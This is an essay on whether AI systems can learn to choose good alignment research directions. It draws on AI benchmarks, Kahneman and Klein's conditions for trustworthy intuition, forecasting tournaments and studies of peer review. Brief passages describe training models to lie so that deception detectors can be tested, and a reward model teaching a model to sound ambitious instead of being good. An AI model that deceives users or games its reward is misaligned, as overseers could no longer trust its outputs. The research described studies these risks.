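# Can AI systems acquire research taste for alignment research?

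## What research taste is and why automated alignment research needs it

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and to check that they do. Some of it involves experiments on existing models, such as training a model to lie and then testing whether a detector can identify the lies, and some concerns systems that nobody has built yet. Research taste is skill at judging, before doing the work, which problems and approaches are worth pursuing. A researcher with poor taste or bad luck can spend a year executing a project well and still answer a question that doesn't matter, while an equally able colleague produces a result that other people need.

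The choice is between research directions. A research direction is a problem and a broad approach to it, and a team can commit time and compute (the processor time that experiments use) to pursuing it.

Definitions of research taste differ mostly in how much they include. The *Research Taste* page on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, describes it as an "intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) includes designing experiments and interpreting their results as well as picking problems. Calling taste a skill sets a stricter standard than calling it an intuition, because skill is judged by how often choices turn out well, and even a strong intuition can be wrong. The stricter standard suits AI systems better, because a language model will give a fluent, confident opinion on any research proposal,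 and its fluency is no evidence that the opinion is good.

### Three abilities under one name

People use "taste" to refer to several abilities, and a person or a model may have one without the others. A funder with ten applications needs to judge proposals that other people wrote. A doctoral student without a project needs to generate a good proposal. A researcher four months into a project with weak results needs to decide whether to continue or abandon it, with new evidence arriving every week and after already putting in a lot of effort.

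Some evidence suggests that current models are better at proposing experiments than at judging which are most valuable. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six leading models seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, predicted whether each would pass a threshold the model had set, and ranked the five. A separate agent then attempted every experiment, and other models assessed the results. Of the 415 proposed experiments, 194 were rated sound, valuable and new. A model's first choice matched the most valuable experiment more often than a random pick would, but Kanke found no evidence that it did better than picking whichever experiment the model had written down first. The evidence is limited because the study used only seven papers and relied on other models as assessors, but it is a reason to be wary of inferring good judgement from good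 ideas.

Generating research ideas involves more than one skill. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals that models wrote based on the literature up to 2025 with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models took up the communities' tasks and methods but rarely proposed the specific approaches that researchers went on to pursue.

In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports a test that comes close to measuring how well models decide whether to continue or abandon a line of research. Its staff found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. They showed various models only the work up to that moment and asked for the next step. Another model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the human's or the AI's step was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51%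 of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. Because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human's choice had room for improvement, the results show progress between models but not whether models choose better than people. The test also covered only small decisions, such as what to try next when a training run keeps crashing, whereas dropping a whole line of research is a bigger decision with much slower feedback.

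### What a choice of direction involves

Suppose a small alignment team has six months and must choose between two projects, both of which address real problems.

The supervision project tests whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The weak model stands in for human supervisors, and the strong model for a future system more capable than they are. The team trains the strong model on the weak model's answers, including the mistakes, and measures where its performance falls between the weak model's own score (the floor) and the score the strong model reaches when trained on correct answers (the ceiling).

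The deception project aims to build a detector that flags when a model is deceiving its user. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) write in *TASTE* that progress on this problem is hard to verify because it depends on accurately attributing beliefs and intentions to a model.

Informed people could disagree about whether it matters more to supervise systems more capable than humans or to detect deceptive models. If people cannot supervise more capable systems, training on human feedback stops working just when the stakes are highest. But a deceptive model might pass every other safety test, so a working detector would make all those tests more reliable.

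The supervision project is more tractable because it has a number to improve and its experiments are short. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on this problem, and they recovered 97% of the gap between floor and ceiling in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers had recovered roughly 23% in about a week. The deception team has to decide what it means for a model to believe something before it can score anything. It could train models to deceive on purpose and test the detector on those, but it might end up with a detector for traces of that particular training rather than for deception.

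When the team judges novelty, the 97% counts against another attempt at the same set-up, because there is little left to find. It is still unclear why the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and a proposal to investigate that would be newer but also harder.

The team also has to consider the expected result, including what it would learn from failure. If a supervision experiment fails, the low score gives the team a reason to try the next idea, but if a deception detector fails, the team won't know whether the detector is poor or the model has no stable belief to detect. Even success would be hard to interpret, because a high score on models built to lie is weak evidence of how the detector would perform on a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it.

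Researchers have no agreed way to weigh these considerations against each other. A team that always followed tractability would keep returning to the supervision problem, while one that looked only at importance might spend years on questions it had no means of answering. Baig and colleagues explain that they built a benchmark from experienced researchers' preferences because some proposals are much more important or tractable than others, and a poor start can waste substantial time.

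### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

The two projects differ most in how easily anyone can tell whether the work has succeeded. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. Crisp tasks include writing code for an experiment someone else has specified and proving a theorem about a supervision method. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and competent experts may disagree about the output. Fuzzy tasks include deciding what a paper's findings imply for the safety of other models and judging whether a set of tests covers enough of the situations a model will encounter in use.

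Some fuzzy tasks are easy. People can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, for example, though they would struggle to write down the criteria. The problem is with what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement of the result is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in it without good evidence, until experiment and Einstein's special relativity forced them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research, which includes assessing whether individual directions are worth pursuing, as a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task. On their account, human approval is therefore not a reliable test of research taste in alignment.

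Bowkis and colleagues also argue that alignment contains more fuzzy work than capabilities research, which tries to make models better at tasks. A capabilities researcher trains a model, scores it on a benchmark, changes the training and repeats. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a deployed model will take a harmful action that its developers did not intend, but cannot safely find out by deploying it and waiting. Alignment researchers therefore use measurable proxies, such as honesty tests, probes of a model's internal workings, and trials on weaker and safer models. Judging how much these proxies reveal about a deployed model's behaviour is itself fuzzy work. Tasks that look crisp can also involve fuzzy work. An agent that automatically attacks a model to elicit bad behaviour must still decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret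 an ambiguous transcript.

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is more hopeful about a large part of the field. He sorts research by how it can be evaluated. In "number-go-up" work the main test is whether a metric improved, and in "normal science" people check whether a hypothesis fits the data or the mathematics is correct. In "conceptual research" experiments and proofs don't help much, so people have to judge the work by thinking about it. Carlsmith counts much alignment research as normal science, which humanity has a fairly good record of evaluating, and expects automated work of that kind to help with the conceptual research that remains. He disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues mainly about how far experiments can settle the fuzzy questions, rather than produce more results that somebody must interpret.

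### Why automate alignment research

The main reason to automate alignment research is speed. Carlsmith describes a feedback loop in which capable AI systems build still more capable ones. If safety work continues to depend on humans, who are slow and scarce by comparison, it will fall behind unless little of it is necessary or developers hold back. Carlsmith therefore proposes aiming first for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. This is an AI that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argues that building it is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the MVP and then have its help with the rest. Humans might still check the work, but "all the cognitive tasks" includes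 choosing what to work on, and a system that could only follow instructions would leave every choice to the scarce humans.

How urgent this is depends on whether AI research will accelerate in this way. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), records disagreement among experts on that point. Some see AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

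Automation has since advanced considerably, at least in executing research tasks. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

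*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported a more dramatic-sounding figure that month, the company's own estimate. However, Claude could lead a piece of work without having chosen it. Kanke cites a 2026 risk assessment of agents inside four leading AI companies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The assessment found no evidence that any of the four companies relied on agents to set research agendas.

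The choice of research direction matters more when experiments take little human time. When an experiment took months to build, a researcher might choose a direction once or twice a year, and slow coding limited how much a bad choice could waste. Anthropic observes that writing the code, running the experiment and producing the result now take almost no human time. One person can, in an afternoon, commit agents to weeks of work on a direction. A poor choice uses up compute and the attention of people who can read the results, both of which remain scarce.

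Jaffe and Sherburn measure experimental taste as compute efficiency, so a researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the compute has twice the expert's taste. The best model they tested reached 2.3 times their expert baseline, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This is a striking result for experiment design, but it doesn't show whether the model would have picked a problem worth solving, because Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problems and made success easy to verify with quick feedback.

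Anthropic argues that most progress in AI is incremental: researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If so, research would speed up even if models never acquired good taste. This is plausible where a benchmark can measure each improvement, but in alignment, many fast experiments on a poor proxy would mostly teach researchers about the proxy.

### What training requires

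Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors in predicting what comes next in an enormous amount of text. This gives the model wide knowledge, including knowledge of how researchers write about good and bad ideas. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

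For a crisp task, a program can often compute the reward, for example by running tests on the model's code. For a fuzzy task, developers commonly use a reward model, a model whose scores serve as the training signal for another model. They ask people to pick the better answer in many pairs, then train the reward model to score the preferred answers higher. The reward model can then score new answers far faster than people could, but it also learns people's mistakes. If researchers tend to favour proposals that sound ambitious, the reward model will learn to give such proposals higher scores, and the model being trained will learn to sound ambitious.

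Training a model to have research taste would require a reward for it, and alignment has little to base one on. Carlsmith notes that the field is young, with few examples of good work and few experts who can give feedback. Human researchers presumably acquire their taste from experience, but experience teaches reliable intuition only when there are regular patterns and adequate feedback, conditions identified by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. This leaves open what a model could learn this judgement from and how anyone would know that it had.

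## When expert intuition can be trusted

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree when they began the collaboration that became *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), but they ended up agreeing about most things, including how to tell whether to trust a professional's intuition. Klein had spent much of his career looking for ways to get executives to rely on intuition, while Kahneman had spent much of his running experiments in which it failed.

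### Firefighters, nurses and clinicians

Klein belongs to the naturalistic decision making school, which studies experienced people at work. The school grew out of research on chess. Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters quickly identified the most promising moves, while mediocre players often failed to consider them at all. William Chase and Herbert Simon later estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns at sight. Strong players need about ten years of serious play to learn that many.

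Klein and two colleagues studied commanders of firefighting companies, who must decide quickly with incomplete information. The researchers expected each commander to compare two options, but commanders usually came up with only one. A commander imagined carrying it out and gave the order if it seemed likely to work. If it had a flaw, the commander tried to fix it, and turned to another option only when that failed. The method worked because the commanders had learned from more than ten years of fires which ideas to think of first.

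Similarly, some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers went through particular incidents with them and identified a set of signs. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. After confirming the findings with nurses at another hospital, the researchers wrote a training programme to teach new nurses the signs.

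Kahneman's school, known as heuristics and biases, studies errors of judgement. It goes back to a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl, who reviewed about 20 studies comparing predictions made by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The predictions were about outcomes such as academic success and violent behaviour. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information that the clinicians had.

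Kahneman read Meehl's book in 1955, while he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After each interview, he felt strongly that he knew the candidate and could predict how well he would do in combat. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but Kahneman remained just as confident about the next candidate. He called this experience the illusion of validity.

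The two schools also hold experts to different standards. Klein's school usually relies on colleagues' opinions, provided there is some evidence that a good reputation reflects good results. Kahneman's school compares the expert's predictions with the best that anyone could make from the same information. A clinician who outperforms every novice would therefore count as an expert for Klein, but could still fall short of Kahneman's standard by predicting less accurately than a formula with a few variables. Research taste is mostly judged by reputation among colleagues, so it is unclear how well researchers would do by Kahneman's stricter standard.

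### Intuition as recognition

Both men accept Simon's 1992 account of intuition. A cue in the situation brings up information stored in the expert's memory, and that information contains the answer. In Simon's words, "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A nurse can see that a baby is gravely ill in much the same way that she notices a friend looks tired.

Kahneman and Klein argue that skilled intuition requires a high-validity environment, meaning one where the cues a judge can see are stably related to later events or to the outcomes of possible actions. The judge need not be able to name the cues, but they have to exist. For example, a burning building probably gives early signs of collapse that a fire commander can recognise.

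The judge must also have an adequate opportunity to learn the cues through prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. A chess master needs something like 10,000 hours of practice, while a child needs far less to learn to tell dogs from cats. Even an experienced firefighter may lack the relevant practice for a skyscraper fire in which the heat shielding around the supports is unexpectedly damaged.

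Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a clear consensus since the 1990s that such expertise exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions. Meeting those conditions may not be enough. Kahneman and Klein expect sufficiently talented people to develop skill eventually wherever there are valid cues and good feedback. But they also mention baseball scouts, who had ample opportunity to learn and still gave too much weight to a player's appearance and neglected variables that mattered.

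High validity is compatible with a lot of uncertainty. Poker players can't know which cards will come, and a good player loses many hands, but skill at identifying favourable bets improves results over time. If choosing research directions is like poker, a researcher with excellent taste will still back many projects that fail. A single failure or success is then weak evidence about the researcher's taste, and measuring taste requires a long series of choices.

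Kahneman and Klein also see creative intuition as the recognition of patterns that only a few people can find. Garry Kasparov saw possibilities that other grandmasters missed, but weaker players could appreciate them once someone led them through the position. Similarly, few people quickly find the word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket", but everyone who hears "sky" accepts it. These intuitions are easy to check because chess and word puzzles are high-validity environments. Where validity is low, colleagues may be unable to tell an exceptional insight from an odd opinion.

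### Where experience misleads

In some environments no amount of practice helps. Kahneman and Klein say the future prices of individual stocks have near-zero validity, because if public information could predict that a stock would rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price. Their other example is long-range political forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from highly educated, experienced experts and found fifteen years later that they had done no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible because large historical developments are too complex to foresee. They give the example of the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao. If those had been female, the twentieth century would have been very different, but nobody can say how.

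Some people will do well in such environments by luck and believe they have skill. Kahneman and Klein think the financial industry is full of examples.

Misleading feedback is worse than no feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments that teach wrong intuitions "wicked". His main example is an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The physician felt patients' tongues and did not wash his hands between patients. His predictions came true because he was spreading the disease, and every new case must have made him more confident in his method.

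*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) argues that researchers disagreed about experts because decision researchers had mostly studied fields such as clinical psychology, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied fields such as physics. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary, the review found expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. It found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. The professions in the first group tended to have predictable outcomes, good feedback and material that stayed the same while the expert examined it. A single profession can also include some tasks that experts do well and others that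 they do poorly.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be expert with hard data such as accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, meaning skill at some of a profession's tasks but little or none at others, and they believe it is the rule. Weather forecasters, for instance, predict temperature better than hail.

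This affects how to interpret the presence of physicists and mathematicians on the good list. Solving a physics problem is a different task from choosing which problem to spend the next three years on, and a person could be excellent at solving problems with no special skill at choosing them. Differences in feedback make that more likely. Kahneman observes that professionals often receive ample feedback on their short-term judgements, while feedback on their long-term ones is delayed, sparse and ambiguous. Their short-term success then gives them confidence that they carry over to long-term judgements.

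### Why confidence is a poor guide

People can't tell by introspection whether an intuition comes from skill. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, a student finishing university who read fluently at age four. When asked to guess her grade average, most people immediately think of a figure about as impressive as her early reading, but the correlation between early reading and university grades is too low to justify that guess. They have answered an easier question, how precocious she was, without noticing the substitution.

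People's confidence in a judgement often depends on whether the information behind it fits together, rather than on how good that information is. Several weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another can therefore make them feel very certain. They then state the judgement assertively, and others believe it more than they should.

Klein's experts seemed less prone to this. Structural engineers and weather forecasters tend to refuse questions outside their competence and to know who could answer them better. Kahneman and Klein link this restraint to standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. People seem to need much the same conditions to learn the limits of their skill as to acquire the skill itself.

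Both men recommend Klein's "premortem" for groups about to commit to a plan. The members imagine that the plan has failed disastrously and spend two minutes writing down why. The exercise brings out doubts that people tend to suppress once their organisation has settled on a decision.

### Why simple formulas beat experts

Many studies followed Meehl's comparison. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies of human health and behaviour in which people and formulas had predicted the same things. Kahneman and Klein report that formulas were more accurate in 63 of 136 studies, clinicians were more accurate in 8, and there was no difference in 65.

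Those figures are close to the most favourable for formulas. Grove and colleagues report that formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians did so in 6% to 16%. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. The clinicians' experience made no difference to the result, and they did relatively worse when the information included an interview.

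One prediction in this literature is fairly close to research taste. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, Robyn Dawes illustrates Meehl's finding with faculty ratings of new doctoral graduates. A weighted sum of test scores, earlier grades and ratings of recommendation letters predicts such ratings better than the intuition of people who are supposed to be skilled at predicting them. But these ratings are faculty opinions, so the example shows how to forecast a researcher's reputation, not the value of the research.

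Kahneman and Klein don't think these results show that clinicians are foolish, because most of the tasks had low validity and the formulas were often wrong too. There was also no evidence in the studies that clinicians had missed a strong cue that a formula had found. People usually find simple, valid cues if they have enough experience and rapid feedback. Formulas do better when the cues are weak because statistics can detect faint regularities that a person would miss, and a formula applies them consistently. Formulas also do better in highly predictable work, such as running an airport's automatic trains, where people fail through occasional lapses of attention.

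### Goldberg's imitation of the experts

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) shows the value of consistency most clearly. Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. They worked only from each patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed every patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic, so Goldberg could check the ratings against those diagnoses.

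For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to predict that psychologist's own ratings as closely as possible. He did not use the diagnoses in the fitting, so the formula only imitated the psychologist. Yet for 86% of the psychologists, the formula predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist did. The figure was the same when he fitted the formulas on half the patients and tested them on the other half, and it was still 72% when he fitted them on only a tenth.

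A little algebra shows how a copy can beat its original. Accuracy here means the correlation with the true diagnosis, where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one:

Psychologist's accuracy = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

Imitation's accuracy = *G* × *R*ₑ

*R*ₑ measures how well the best weighted sum of scores predicts the diagnoses, and *R*ₛ measures how well the imitation predicts the psychologist's ratings. *G* is the correlation between the predictions of those two formulas, so it is high if the psychologist gives the scores roughly the right weights. *C* measures any valid insight that a weighted sum can't express, such as knowing that two scores together mean something they don't mean separately.

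The imitation gains accuracy because *R*ₛ drops out, which removes the effect of tiredness, boredom and changes of mind, but it loses the term containing *C*. For the typical psychologist, *G* was 0.68, *R*ₑ was 0.46 and *R*ₛ was 0.77. Weighting the scores therefore contributed about 0.24 to the psychologist's accuracy, and the imitation raised this to 0.31. The psychologists had some insight beyond the weighted sum, but this added only a few hundredths to their accuracy, less than their inconsistency took away.

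| Method of prediction | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical imitation of one psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Simple formula derived from diagnoses | 0.44 |
| Best weighted sum for these patients | 0.46 |

The imitations often beat the psychologists, but not by much. Averaging the 29 psychologists' judgments improved accuracy more, and imitating that average brought no further improvement. The largest gain came from using real diagnoses to weight the scores. Kahneman and Klein emphasise consistency, citing a review in which Karelaia and Hogarth found that consistency explained much of the advantage of formulas over people. In Goldberg's data, though, the typical psychologist lost more accuracy by weighting the scores wrongly than by being inconsistent.

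Goldberg meant his method for situations in which nobody has reliable information about outcomes. This makes it attractive for research taste, because a developer could collect researchers' judgements of proposals without waiting years to see how the projects turn out. A reward model trained on such judgements also imitates the judges, but with a much more flexible formula. Both Goldberg's formulas and reward models keep any misconception that the judges share. The psychometricians Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser noted this limit of methods like Goldberg's in a passage he quotes.

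### What an algorithm needs

Klein's school distrusts algorithms partly because the requirements for building a good one are strict. Kahneman and Klein list five requirements. They are easiest to follow in the case of personal loans, where algorithms have largely replaced loan officers.

1. The builders must be confident that they have the right variables. A lender can use objective facts about the applicant in place of an officer's impression of reliability.
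2. There must be a reliable, measurable criterion, such as whether the borrower defaulted.
3. There must be a body of similar cases. A bank has records of many earlier loans.
4. The benefit must justify the cost, as it easily does for a decision that a bank makes every day.
5. Conditions must be unlikely to change so much that the algorithm becomes obsolete.

Kahneman and Klein report that algorithms made lending decisions faster, cheaper and fairer. They still want people to supervise any algorithm that replaces human judgement and to watch for changes in its environment. This is difficult because operators become more passive and less vigilant once an algorithm makes the decisions, a tendency known as automation bias.

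The algorithms in these studies combined a short list of numbers. A language model can read an entire research proposal, so nobody has to decide in advance which variables to give it. Its judgments also don't vary with fatigue or mood, although it may answer the same question differently on different attempts unless its developers fix or average its answers. But training it on outcomes still requires a criterion and many similar cases, and alignment research is short of both.

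### Learning in one setting and judging in another

The need for stable conditions is part of a more general problem, which Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) analyse in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*. They distinguish the setting where a person learns from the target setting where the person applies the lesson. A learning environment is kind when the information in the two settings matches, and wicked when it systematically differs.

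Their example is a manager who uses a test to choose job applicants. If the test predicts performance equally well among past and present applicants, the environment is kind, even if the prediction is rough. The environment becomes wicked if the manager hires only people with high scores and never finds out how the others would have done. It is also wicked if the best graduates stop applying and the manager doesn't notice, or if new employees get such good mentoring that almost anyone would have succeeded. In the extreme case, the manager judges applicants by something unrelated to performance, such as appearance.

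This differs from Kahneman and Klein's idea of validity. A very noisy setting has low validity, but it can be kind, because a learner who sees enough cases will get the right answer on average. In a wicked setting, more cases may repeat the same bias. Hogarth and colleagues point out that people tend to assume a match by default, and that it is unclear even in theory how someone should correct for missing observations.

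Such mismatches can easily arise in research. A funder who follows only funded projects is like the manager who sees only high scorers. Hogarth and colleagues also describe the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid whatever once went badly and so never discover that they were wrong about it. For example, a research group that drops an approach after one discouraging experiment stops collecting the evidence that could change its mind.

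Their proposed remedy is to construct kind environments. Hogarth and Soyer let people experience simulated outcomes of random processes, one after another, before answering probability questions that people typically get wrong, and their answers were quite accurate. The method requires knowing the process well enough to simulate it, which is easy for a probability puzzle but hard for a field whose long-term results are unknown.

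### What the forecasting tournaments found

Kahneman and Klein inferred from experts' failure to outdo novices that long-range political forecasting is impossible. One weakness of this inference is that a group can do badly on average and still contain a few people with real skill. Tetlock and his colleagues could later look for such people when IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, organised a forecasting tournament. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports on more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made about 199 events over two years.

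The organisers used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that occurs scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 2. Saying 50% on a yes-or-no question always scores 0.5. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe.

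Forecasting skill was, in the words of Mellers and colleagues, "surprisingly consistent over time". Each year the team put its most accurate forecasters, the top 2%, into elite groups of "superforecasters". *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that they stayed highly accurate two years in a row, across hundreds of questions on a wide range of topics. If their success had been luck, their accuracy should have fallen back towards the average the following year.

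The tournament had several of the features that Shanteau associated with poor performance. Circumstances kept changing, feedback on most questions was slow, and forecasters had no tested decision aids and had to rely on subjective judgement. His list is therefore a guide to where skill is rare, but skill is still possible in a field that matches much of it.

The results conflict less with Kahneman and Klein than they may seem to. Tetlock's earlier experts forecast up to five years ahead, on questions such as whether apartheid would end without violence, whereas the tournament covered only events within two years. The forecasters also relied on deliberate reasoning rather than recognising patterns at a glance. Those who deliberated longer and updated their forecasts more often tended to be more accurate, as did those who were trained in probabilistic reasoning and those who worked in teams.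 Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, and careful reasoning may succeed even where people cannot develop reliable intuitions from experience. However, the participants were volunteers with above-average intelligence and political knowledge, so their success is weak evidence about ordinary professionals.

Identifying the best forecasters requires scoring their predictions. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) recommends tournaments because they reveal which people, teams or algorithms are more accurate on which topics, whereas ordinary debate lets forecasters hide their failures. But scoring requires questions with definite answers, such as whether the United Nations General Assembly will recognise a Palestinian state by a given date. Whether a research direction is worth pursuing has no such answer unless someone can break the question down into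 narrower predictions that can later be checked.

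## Whether alignment research offers regular patterns and timely feedback

Whether alignment research meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions depends on how regular its projects' outcomes are, and on how soon and how clearly researchers learn of them. The field is too young to have long records, so some of the best evidence on regularity comes from machine learning conferences and the careers of physicists.

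### How well reviewers judge finished papers

The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, have twice tested whether their reviewers agree. In 2014 the programme chairs gave about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that, of the 166 papers that went through the whole process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43 (25.9%). Each committee therefore rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

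*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger repeat in 2021, with 882 papers and reviewers who did not know about the experiment. The two committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers. If each had accepted 22.7% of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, so they disagreed about a third less often than chance would predict. Again, each committee rejected about half (50.6%) of the papers that the other accepted.

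Some of these papers were close calls, and counting those as agreements lowers the disagreement rate to 16.0%. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

The two committees agreed least about which papers were best. NeurIPS selects a few accepted papers for a talk or a "spotlight". One committee selected 29 of the duplicated papers and the other 25, with only three in common, which is 8% less disagreement than random selection would give. This matters for research taste because a team choosing a direction is looking for one of the few excellent options, and ruling out the bad ones is only part of that.

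Even co-authors ranking the papers they had written together disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time. Authors also put their papers' chance of acceptance at about 70%, but only about 25% of papers were accepted.

Cortes and Lawrence used the 2014 scores to estimate how much of a reviewer's opinion other reviewers share. They split each score into three parts:

score = *f* + *b* + *ε*

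Here *f* is the part of the score common to all the paper's reviewers, *b* is the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and *ε* is that reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. The variances were 1.28 for *f*, 0.24 for *b* and 1.27 for *ε*. After correcting for harshness, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

Agreement between reviewers doesn't show that they are right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted papers for having long reference lists. They therefore looked up how many citations the 2014 papers had received seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review score and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, so there was no detectable relation. Reviewers' answers to a separate question, about whether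 the paper might have a major impact, correlated slightly better with citations, at 0.16. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had the highest correlation, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers make reviewers more confident and are also easier to cite.

Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers and found that their scores did correlate with later citations, though weakly (0.22). They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. However, one rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

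These correlations probably understate reviewers' ability somewhat. The accepted papers had all scored well, and this narrow range of scores weakens the correlations. Citations are also only a proxy for scientific worth. But the reviewers had an easier task than someone choosing a research direction, because they could already see the results. Researchers judging proposals, as in Baig and colleagues' benchmark, have less evidence to use.

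### Luck and skill over a career

A career offers a longer series of choices than a single paper. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) reconstructed the publication records of scientists in seven disciplines, including about 2,900 physicists. It measured a paper's impact by its citations after ten years and identified each scientist's most-cited paper.

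A scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their publications. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize in physics for the first paper he published, while John Fenn did his prizewinning work in chemistry after Yale had forced him to retire. Scientists tend to publish their most-cited paper within about twenty years of their first, but the number of papers they write each year fully explains this. When Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each scientist's papers, the shuffled careers looked the same as the real ones.

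This finding counts against the idea that experience teaches taste. If scientists learned to choose better projects, and better projects drew more citations, their later papers should be cited more than their earlier ones. Perhaps scientists learn what they can about choosing projects before they publish much, or the feedback is too poor for them to keep learning. Or their choices may improve while something else, such as having less time for each paper, holds the results back.

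Scientists did differ from one another, however. Those whose other papers had many citations also tended to have a more highly cited best paper, to a degree that luck alone could not explain. Sinatra and colleagues modelled the impact of a paper as a product:

impact = *Q* × *p*

*Q* is specific to the scientist and stays the same throughout a career, while *p* is the potential of the particular project, which counts as luck in the model. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the variation in log impact can be split between the two factors. The fitted variances were 0.21 for *Q* and 0.93 for *p*, so the scientist accounts for 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.93), or about 18%, of the variation between papers.

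The same figures can be used to estimate how many papers an observer would need to see to recognise an unusually good scientist. If the observer averages the log impact of *n* papers, the share of the variation in that average that is due to the scientist is 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.93/*n*), which is 53% for five papers and 82% for twenty. A scientist can realistically write twenty papers, but few people choose twenty research directions in a career.

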